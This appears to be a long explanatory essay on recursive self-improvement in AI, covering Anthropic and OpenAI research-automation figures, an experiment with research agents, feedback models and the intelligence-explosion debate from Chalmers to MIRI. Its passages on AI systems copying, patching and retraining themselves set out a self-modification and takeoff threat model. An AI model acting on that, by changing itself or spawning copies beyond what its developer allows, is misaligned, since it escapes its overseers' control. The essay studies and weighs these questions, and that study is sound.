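Other Anthropic figures show how much the work still depends on staff. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions used to set up, direct and supervise AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

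Outsiders have had some chance to check such claims. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little information about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The newer index at least starts from records of real work rather than people's impressions.

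Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. METR has since completed a study with close to that level of access. It worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, saw unpublished results and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers using the models mainly as assistants and so far depending little on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these could soon matter more. The study also estimated that AI use had helped nearly double the pace of Anthropic's progress. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

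In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices.

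These figures measure how much work people give to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* distinguishes this from the number of researchers that agents could replace. OpenAI's data on success are more informative. Among tasks with a clear outcome, agents' success rates rose from January to July for several task lengths. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful attempts. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

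OpenAI describes this as progress towards recursive self-improvement. The claim is reasonable by its definition of an intern, though an intern can be very useful to a laboratory without being able to run one. Stronger claims have followed. According to The Random Archivist's personal newsletter, *2027*, OpenAI classified a model called Astra 6.2 as "High" in AI self-improvement in November 2026. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model could reach that level without building a successor, if it helped researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

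### What happened when researchers set the questions

OpenAI also said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page description of the model doesn't mention this. To test a harder skill than improving a predefined score, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked members of the original research teams to grade the results.

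One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing resources for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

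The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People still had to repair one bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

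The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original teams, but gave them up after small and badly designed tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

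More time or money would probably not have solved the problem, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents could get feedback from an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they needed to design a different study. So they had more trouble deciding which faults mattered and what to do next than finding the faults. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers might use such a reviewer to train better research agents if it can tell good papers from bad ones, but that can't be established from two papers that were both bad.

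They found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents dropped claims when the evidence went against them, even though those claims would have been easier to publish, and supplied code to reproduce their findings.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This could have biased them, but the scores were so low that it probably didn't change the outcome. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. They also don't know how much of the work at a leading laboratory requires open-ended research. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks, agents could contribute a great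 deal even if they still write poor papers.

### Which kinds of self-improvement exist

The table compares all the main cases on the same questions. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues did not change themselves, but the table includes them because they attempted part of the work that an autonomous laboratory would need.

| Case | What changes | Who or what grades it | Does the changed part make later changes? | Does the gain last? | What stays fixed |
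|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Programming tests | Yes | Yes, even with other models | Weights, tests, rules for choosing parents |
| SEAL | Weights | Questions with known answers | Partly; the model writes its training material | Partly; later updates weaken earlier ones | Learning algorithm, template |
| Absolute Zero | Weights | Python interpreter | Partly; the model sets its next problems | Yes, in the trained weights | Learning algorithm, reward rule, problem types |
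| A-Evolve-Training | Weights and choice of training approach | Benchmarks | Results guide the next experiments | Slight gain over four cycles | Benchmarks |
| ScienceBuddy | Scaffold, then weights | Criteria based on scientists' requests and feedback | Each change can help the other | Case studies only | The two-loop method |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Code, training processes and later models | Staff, tests and AI models | Yes, under human direction | Yes, in later models | Human control over priorities |
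| Agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Nothing in the agents | Members of the original research teams | No | No gain to keep | Weights |

Several meanings of "self-improvement" now have clear examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that makes lasting improvements to its own scaffold. Absolute Zero trains a model on its own graded output, and SEAL trains one on its own notes. Both count as self-improvement if a model is still the same model after its weights change. In AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training code and GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna, an existing model helps produce another. The Darwin Gödel Machine also seems to have become better at making improvements, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that its scores rose.

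No public case meets Anthropic's strict definition, under which an AI system designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. In its own index, Anthropic places none of its research at the level this would require. There is also no established case of self-improvement in Lermen's narrow sense, in which an AI understands how its own thinking works and rewrites it directly, or of a model that replaces its own architecture in one step and keeps everything it knows. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* reports that an MIT team has published a study suggesting that AI could work directly on the weights of neural networks. Even if this succeeds, it would meet Lermen's definition only if the system edited its own weights and understood what it was changing.

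## When one improvement makes the next one easier

Self-improvement is recursive when a gain also makes the system better at producing further gains. Many gains don't do this. An agent could repair one of its tools every week for a year without getting better at repairing tools.

Suppose a system's first round of improvement adds 10 points to its score. Its total gain then depends on how much each later round adds compared with the one before.

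| Rounds completed | Each gain 0.6 times the last | Each gain the same | Each gain 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 | 23.1 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | Just under 25 | 200 | 1,867 |

When each gain is r times the last and r is less than 1, the total approaches

first gain ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.6, the total approaches 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 but never passes it, however many rounds follow. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

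A system with a ratio of 0.6 can still be getting better at improving itself. Suppose each round makes it 1.2 times as good at finding improvements. If improvements stay equally hard to find, each gain is 1.2 times the last. If they become twice as hard to find every round, each gain is only 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 times the last. The system's skill at finding improvements grows equally fast in both cases, but in the second its gains shrink toward zero.

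Early results may not show whether the gains are shrinking or growing. Suppose the first round adds 10 points. If each later round adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is 19 after two rounds and can never pass 100. If the ratio is 1.1, the total is 21 after two rounds and has no limit. A test with a margin of error of two points could not distinguish the two totals.

### Growth over time

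Counting rounds leaves out how long each one takes. A continuous version relates the speed of improvement to the system's current ability, A:

speed of improvement = k × Aᵖ

Here k is a constant and the power p measures the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, ability has no effect on speed and progress is steady, as when an unchanging team of engineers does all the work. The table starts with an ability of 1 and sets k at 0.1 per year.

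| Power | First doubling takes | Second | Third | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | No ceiling, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |

A power below 1 slows growth in percentage terms but doesn't set a ceiling. The 25-point ceiling comes from a stricter rule, under which each gain is 40% of the remaining distance to 25.

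In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that has the same halving pattern as the last row. In the argument, computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI systems do the research. Once their speed has doubled, they do the next two years' work in one year, the following two years' work in six months, and so on. The rounds add up to four years, and the twentieth would last about two minutes. Chalmers points out that physics rules out infinite speed, and that Yudkowsky did not endorse the argument in later work.

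Real quantities can follow such a curve for a while. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the accelerating growth of the time and implied an infinite population by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs accelerating growth to last while intelligence rises by several factors of ten, so a few years of acceleration are weak evidence for one. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow, since a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year.

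### Chalmers's argument

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers set out what this requires. He uses AI for artificial intelligence at human level, AI+ for intelligence beyond that of any human, and AI++ for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

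1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems would be a defeater.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it too.

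The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, which Chalmers calls "extendible", better versions should soon follow. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can refine the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain simulation may not, since a more accurate simulation only gets closer to an ordinary brain. But Chalmers thinks brain simulation would help people find an extendible method.

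The third premise contains the recursion. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, and it can therefore design a system 10% more intelligent than the best one people can design. If each later system also designs one 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. This reasoning relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

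Chalmers names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious way for the thesis to fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These increases would compound to a total gain of only about 21%. The thesis would also fail if more intelligent systems weren't better designers, or if humans were already close to the highest possible intelligence, which he considers unlikely.

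Chalmers argues against diminishing returns, saying that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably bring breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He notes that Turing's modest advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. This example shows that small differences between designers can matter enormously for one invention, but the thesis needs the advantage to carry over in full from each generation to the next, which the example doesn't show.

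Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his argument requires every increase to be at least as large as some fixed amount. That is a fair answer to the mathematical point, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers agreed that this may largely be so, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the thesis.

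Chalmers also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher, who teaches better than anyone alive, could train even better teachers, so a "teaching explosion" should follow, but nobody expects one. He suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains in any case. A designer of AI systems can change the machine as well as its training, which removes the limit on capacity, but each improvement may still fail to produce an equal one in the next system.

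The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If each generation scores ten times as much as the last, the scores run 1, 10, 100, 1,000. On a logarithmic scale the same systems score 0, 1, 2, 3, and the explosive growth becomes linear. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also shows that the argument can work without one overall measure of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and is linked to other abilities that people care about.

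That link could be weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems get rapidly better at optimizing algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. Such acceleration seems most likely where a program can check the results. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence.

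### Harder problems and scarce computation

Evidence from other fields suggests that improvements get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because research effort grew enough to offset an 18-fold fall in the progress that a given amount of research produced.

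These figures measure how quickly problems get harder, not how quickly an AI improver would get better. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, an 18-fold fall over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. AI designers who became 14% more productive with every doubling could have kept up the pace without extra staff. Such gains would be easy for some technologies and perhaps impossible for others, so we can't tell from rising difficulty alone whether progress would slow.

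AI research also needs chips, and a smarter researcher doesn't make an experiment run faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training. If good experiments need a lot of computation, adding AI researchers without adding chips will soon bring little benefit.

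Better algorithms may themselves need larger training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation available for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing. Real algorithms are probably not this dependent on scale, but there is evidence that progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones.

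Such limits can produce a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a time and then stalls. For example, if AI can improve only one part of a training run, and that part uses half the computation, then even eliminating that half would only double the run's efficiency. This cap follows from Amdahl's law. As the gains approach it, the feedback fades until AI can improve the other half too.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Nathan Lambert expects losses of this kind to make progress look more linear than exponential. He agrees that models are already improving the process that builds them. But recursive self-improvement as people usually describe it needs a closed loop, larger gains each time, and no loss of efficiency, and he thinks friction undermines all three.

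He doubts, for example, that skill at raising a single score leads to skill at building a model, where the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gets a great deal from three or four, but few people could usefully direct 30 or 40, let alone think of 300 tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. People will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, although he considers this a smaller source of friction.

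Lambert argues from his experience of training models and does not measure the losses. His point about directing agents depends on people having to do it. If models learn to choose good tasks for one another, that limit weakens, but he expects the models to run into the same problem. OpenAI's later figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is still near the low end of his range.

### One laboratory or a whole economy

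Hanson's objection is about where the feedback happens. People have always used tools to make other tools, sometimes in a circle, as when better machine tools make better parts for machine tools. In his 2008 posts, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that bursts of such mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in history had lasted long enough and spread widely enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

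He explained the failure of Engelbart's team to race ahead in the same way. An effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use tools. If AI is similar, a laboratory that kept its improvements to itself would lose access to most of the insights it needed. Rivals would also learn from what it released.

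This objection counts more against one system leaving everyone else behind than against acceleration in general, because feedback can also run through the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in their fullest model. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Under their assumptions, progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. If the loop through algorithms had a strength of 0.6 and two economic loops had strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, none would be enough alone, but together they would reach 1.1. The economic loops are slower because data centres take time to build.

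Some people who study AI risk think the exact threshold matters little. They expect AI to become useful for AI research at about the same time as for other skilled work, so it would make research slightly faster before making it radically faster, which would give the world some warning. The development of programming models supports this view, because they learned to write code in much the same style as people and improved over several years.

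Others expect a sudden jump, but not necessarily because of recursion. Humans can do science and chimpanzees can't, and no cycle of self-redesign produced the difference. If AI systems cross a similar threshold, their abilities could rise sharply before they start improving themselves, and recursion would add to the jump later. This is possible, but the chimpanzee comparison is a single case and is little help in predicting when a neural network would cross such a threshold.

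### The "bootstrap fallacy"

In 2007, Hall reported an objection that goes further than any of these. Some critics hold that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake, which they call the bootstrap fallacy. They could point to a long record of programs with limited ability to learn. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area that people had defined in advance, and the more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but both stopped making progress.

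Animals also seem to support the charge. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI. Humans learn fastest in childhood and then level off. A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. A strong bias lets a system learn quickly from few examples, but only where the bias fits the problem. On this view, any learner fast enough to be useful must be narrow.

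Hall accepted that the evidence from particular machines supported the charge, but denied that the charge applied to all possible machines. He found the example of science most convincing. Each scientist has limited memory, a limited lifespan and fixed habits of thought, yet science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. Scientists have different biases, so when most of them are wrong about something, a maverick may still be right. Hall argued that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build a community of them.

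This is a good answer to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it is weaker as evidence of acceleration. Hall says that science and technology have improved themselves along an exponential trend, but the number of researchers also grew, and in fields such as chip design, this growing effort kept progress steady.

Hall expected a slow takeoff. He thought unlimited feedback would require a whole community of AI systems as able as research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming has turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI does well, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay. Something like a community is still needed, though a laboratory can now run thousands of agents at once.

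### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how strong the feedback in AI research is at present. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation. Leaving out the economic loops, it requires

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

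The first term compares the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so the term is about 1. The third term is about 6.5 when measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One more point on the index therefore takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

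Nobody has measured that middle term directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. A rate of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be getting stronger.

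Multiplying the three terms gives a little under 0.6. Feedback of this strength still amplifies improvements that come from outside. If extra staff and chips made algorithms 10% better, the resulting AI would eventually add about 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of roughly 25%. But the extra gains would shrink toward zero unless people kept adding staff and chips.

The threshold changes considerably with the value used for the first term in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. They list other estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year.

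| Algorithmic efficiency each year | Research effort each year | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | Triples | 15% |
| Grows tenfold | Triples | 7% |
| Triples | Grows fivefold | 23% |

With tenfold progress, the observed 9% would be enough. But the fourfold gain is staff members' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point, which falls short in every row. Engineering is also only part of research, so the effect on research as a whole is probably smaller. Feedback therefore looks more likely than not to be too weak now, but the data can't rule out that it is strong enough.

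An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the next point on the index may help more than the last. METR's estimate that AI use helped nearly double Anthropic's pace doesn't show whether each point helps more than the last, because a pace can double once and then stay there.

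Some people expect the feedback to strengthen soon. Willison (2026) quotes a prediction that Claude will discover "compute multipliers", changes that get more out of the same computation, entirely by itself and at an ever faster rate. Forecasters have been more cautious. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective computation, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, the median was 8%.

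Companies could narrow the range, without revealing how their models work, by publishing how much of their research budgets pays for running AI models and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Almost no such figures are public. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey to help show how far computation limits research. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as many chips, and with both.

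## The comparison with a surgeon operating on their own brain

Any estimate of this feedback assumes that an AI system can improve whatever it uses to make improvements. Cegłowski doubted this in a 2016 talk, which he published on his website, Idle Words. The talk lists many objections to the fear of superintelligent AI, and the "Argument From Brain Surgery" takes up only a few sentences. Cegłowski writes that he can't point to the part of his brain that is "good at neurosurgery", operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. (Ben Carson tried that, he adds, "and look what happened to him". Carson, a retired neurosurgeon, had just failed to win the Republican nomination for president.)

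Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A surgeon can't find the part of their own brain that makes them good at surgery, operate on it, and keep getting better by repeating the operation.
2. The reason is that brains are massively interconnected.
3. AI systems may be just as interconnected, and the evidence so far points that way.
4. A "hard takeoff", meaning a very rapid rise to superhuman intelligence, requires a feature of the AI algorithm that someone can optimize again and again to make the system better at self-improvement.

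Cegłowski implies, but doesn't state, that there may be no such feature, in which case there will be no hard takeoff. This is narrower than claiming that AI systems can't improve themselves at all, so an agent that repairs its own tools isn't a counterexample.

The weak step in the comparison is explaining the difficulty by how interconnected the brain is. Interconnection is not the only obstacle, and with enough copies of the brain it may not be a decisive one. Even if surgical skill sat in a neat, labelled region, the surgeon would have to cut into that region while using it, and would have no second brain if the knife slipped. Now suppose the brain is as tangled as it really is, but the surgeon has a thousand exact copies of it and a way to tell how well each one operates. The surgeon could make a different small change in each copy, keep the best one and repeat the process without ever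 learning where the skill is.

Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains in roughly this way, even though those brains were thoroughly interconnected. Neural network training is more efficient, but it doesn't need to locate a skill either, because it adjusts all the weights at once in whatever direction lowers the loss. Interconnection mainly makes it difficult to make small, precise changes, such as those a surgeon would make.

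Practice is also a much better way for surgeons to improve than operating on their own brains. It changes connections in many parts of the brain, and nobody has to know which ones. Training a model on its own graded output is more like a surgeon's years of training than like brain surgery.

### Why the surgeon can't do it

The surgeon's case is hopeless for several separate reasons. The surgeon has to operate using the same brain that is being cut. There is no spare brain to practise on, and removed tissue can't be put back. Even a surgeon who discovered how to build better neurons would have no way to install them. Nobody knows which change to the brain would make a person better at surgery.

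Being one's own patient is probably the least serious of these problems, as a Soviet surgeon showed in 1961 by removing his own appendix. *Auto-appendectomy in the Antarctic* (Rogozov and Bermel) describes how Leonid Rogozov, aged 27, developed appendicitis at a new polar base where he was the only doctor among twelve people. The ship wouldn't return for a year, and snowstorms ruled out flying. He turned his room into an operating theatre and chose a meteorologist to hand him instruments and a mechanic to hold a mirror and a lamp. The station director stood by in case one of them felt sick. Rogozov prepared syringes and taught the team how to inject him and keep him breathing if he lost consciousness.

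He operated half sitting, under local anaesthetic, and without gloves because he expected to rely on touch. The mirror helped him see, but it showed everything backwards, and he worked mostly by feel. He accidentally injured part of his intestine and had to sew it up. After about half an hour he became weak and dizzy, and from then on he rested for 20 to 25 seconds every few minutes. The operation took an hour and three quarters, and he was back at work within two weeks.

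Operating on himself made the work slower and more dangerous, but still possible. He didn't need his appendix to operate. He knew exactly what to remove, because surgeons had removed the same organ from many other people. He could repair at least some mistakes, and he had helpers who might have saved him from others. Rogozov and Bermel mention an earlier case from 1921, in which a Dr Kane began removing his own appendix and his assistants finished the operation.

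Rogozov's operation was also a repair. It restored his health but didn't make him a better surgeon, so it wouldn't have made a second operation easier. In Cegłowski's comparison, each operation has to make the surgeon better at operating.

### What copying changes

An AI system that can read and write its own files escapes most of these conditions.

| Condition | Surgeon and own brain | Rogozov and his appendix | AI system with access to its files |
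|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient separate from the operator? | No | No | Yes, if the system changes a copy |
| Can the operator work without the organ? | No | Yes | Yes, because the copy needn't be running |
| Is there a spare? | No | He didn't need one | Yes, as many as storage allows |
| Can the operator undo a mistake? | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, by loading the old version |
| Can the operator try many versions? | No | No | Yes, as far as computation allows |
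| Can others receive the same gain? | No | No | Yes, every copy can load it |
| Does the operator know what to change? | No | Yes | Often for a scaffold, rarely for weights |

A computer can also pause a program for much longer than Rogozov could rest, which was less than half a minute at a time. It can save the program's state, stop it for a year and resume at exactly the same point. The old version can stay switched off until the new one has passed its tests. But reloading an old version doesn't undo some of what a faulty copy has already done, such as sending an email or spending money.

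The ability to run many trials matters most, because it partly makes up for not knowing what to change. Suppose that one small change in a thousand would make a system better, and that nobody can tell in advance which one. A surgeon with one brain and one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a good chance of serious injury. A system that tests 3,000 changed copies has a chance of

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

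of finding at least one improvement, and each failure costs only some computation. Improvements may become rarer, though. If each success makes the next one half as likely, ten improvements in a row take about a million trials on average. Copying turns an impossible operation into an expensive one, and the expense depends on how quickly good changes run out and how much each test costs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine already works much like the surgeon with a thousand copies, but it edits only its scaffold, which is ordinary code with readable names. A test on a copy is also useful only if it would reveal the faults that matter, which is harder to ensure when testing a system's goals than when testing its ability to fix bugs.

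The right-hand column of the table describes a system with access that most models don't have. A chatbot model normally can't read or overwrite its own weights, or start another copy of itself. Its developer can do all of this. At present, then, the spare copies are mostly the developer's to operate on, and an AI system can work on them only as far as the developer allows.

### Which improvements MIRI's replies cover

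The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Its 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* went through the talk point by point. MIRI accepted that humans can't improve themselves by brain surgery, but called this one of the obvious ways humans and AI systems might differ. A person who discovered a better way to build neurons probably couldn't use it. An AI system that found a more efficient way to do its calculations could "push a patch to itself, restart, and then start working better". It could also copy its source code and quickly build a "child" agent.

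MIRI's example of a patch replaces multiplications with bit shifts. Computers store numbers in binary, where 5 is 101. Shifting the digits one place to the left gives 1010, which is 10, so the shift doubles the number. A shift needs much less circuitry than a full multiplication, and a neural network does an enormous number of multiplications, so the saving could be large. But one shift can only multiply or divide by 2, 4, 8 and so on. Multiplying by a weight of 3 takes a shift and an addition, since 3x = 2x + x. A weight such as 3.1 takes several more steps or has to be rounded, and rounding slightly changes the network's answers.

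Even a perfect patch of this kind only gives the same answers sooner, as if the surgeon had quicker hands but no better judgement. This is still a gain, since a faster system can do more research in a day, but it doesn't improve the skill Cegłowski was talking about.

The "child" agent could in principle cover more, but an exact copy has the same abilities as its parent, so the child is better only if the parent changes something. Source code without weights gives only an untrained network, so for current models a more intelligent child usually means a new training run. MIRI also mentioned that an AI system could learn new subjects faster by improving its basic learning algorithm. This would help a later model, or a system that keeps learning while it runs, but not a system whose weights stay fixed.

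The reply also argues more broadly that people can learn but have little ability to improve their ability to learn, whereas better software and hardware make it easier to produce better software and hardware. MIRI wrote that using chips to design better chips was already much more impressive than using people to make better people. That is hard to dispute, but growing numbers of engineers used computers to design each new generation of chips. The example therefore shows that machines are easier to improve than people, but not that they can improve themselves without human help.

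MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the organization's views, makes a more general argument. Much of an AI system is digital, so people can quickly redesign and update it even after its release. From this, MIRI infers that AI systems can modify themselves far more rapidly and fundamentally than humans can. For example, the human birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking, which limited the growth of the brain. By contrast, developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

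Extra chips let a developer run more copies of a trained model, or let each copy reason for longer, but a larger network still needs training.

Digital storage makes a model's weights easy to change, but not easy to improve. MIRI explains why in a later part of the same document, on the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. Modern AI systems are "grown", not designed, and engineers can't explain why a model makes a given choice. If engineers don't know which of several billion numbers to alter, the model needs some special insight to do better, and running on those numbers doesn't by itself provide any. MIRI's replies address the surgeon's lack of a spare brain, inability to undo a cut and inability to add neurons, but they don't explain how a model would know which weights to change.

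### "What would you change in your own brain?"

Sceptics have argued this point by imagining a person with all the advantages of software. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 online conversation, Yudkowsky suspected that even he would improve explosively if he could "backup, branch, and edit himself". One sceptical reader asked what improvements anyone would make to their own brain with those abilities, and could think of two strategies.

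One option was to add neurons everywhere. For an AI system, this amounts to using more hardware and a larger network, which developers already do, so the recursive part adds nothing. The other option was to study the brains of very clever people and make one's own more like them. That might work for most of us, but it would do little for the cleverest person alive, who would have no better brain to copy. The reader guessed that a system would need fairly understandable code before it could meaningfully improve itself.

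Another reader, who admitted to knowing very little neuroscience, came up with a longer list in five minutes. The person could use less of a fixed amount of computing power for vision and movement, and more for abstract thought. In a simulated brain, they could delete the neurons' waste products directly and never need to rest. They could study the states in which they think best and learn to enter them at will. They could also find circuits that do something simple and replace them with a few lines of code, restoring the backup if anything went wrong.

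The most interesting suggestion was to cut away neurons that contribute little. Suppose this produces slightly worse copies that cost only 10% as much to run, and that these copies can do 90% of the person's thinking. The cost of the same amount of thought falls to

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

of what it was, so the person can think about five times as much on the same computer. Even if the cheap copies cost nothing at all, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to tenfold.

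This is good evidence that a person with backups could find improvements. But nearly everything on the list saves computation or brings out existing ability more often, and none of it is a better way of reasoning. Backups make it safe to try an idea, and many trials can sometimes make up for not having one, but editing a mind deliberately still requires knowing what a better mind would look like.

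### Why clever people don't make themselves cleverer

François Chollet thought the search for a better brain was a mistake. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues that if the brain determined how well a person solves problems, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but they don't. He thought circumstances now limit people more than their brains do, and that a clever child who grew up in the jungle would be a "hairless ape". Improving only the brain would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more.

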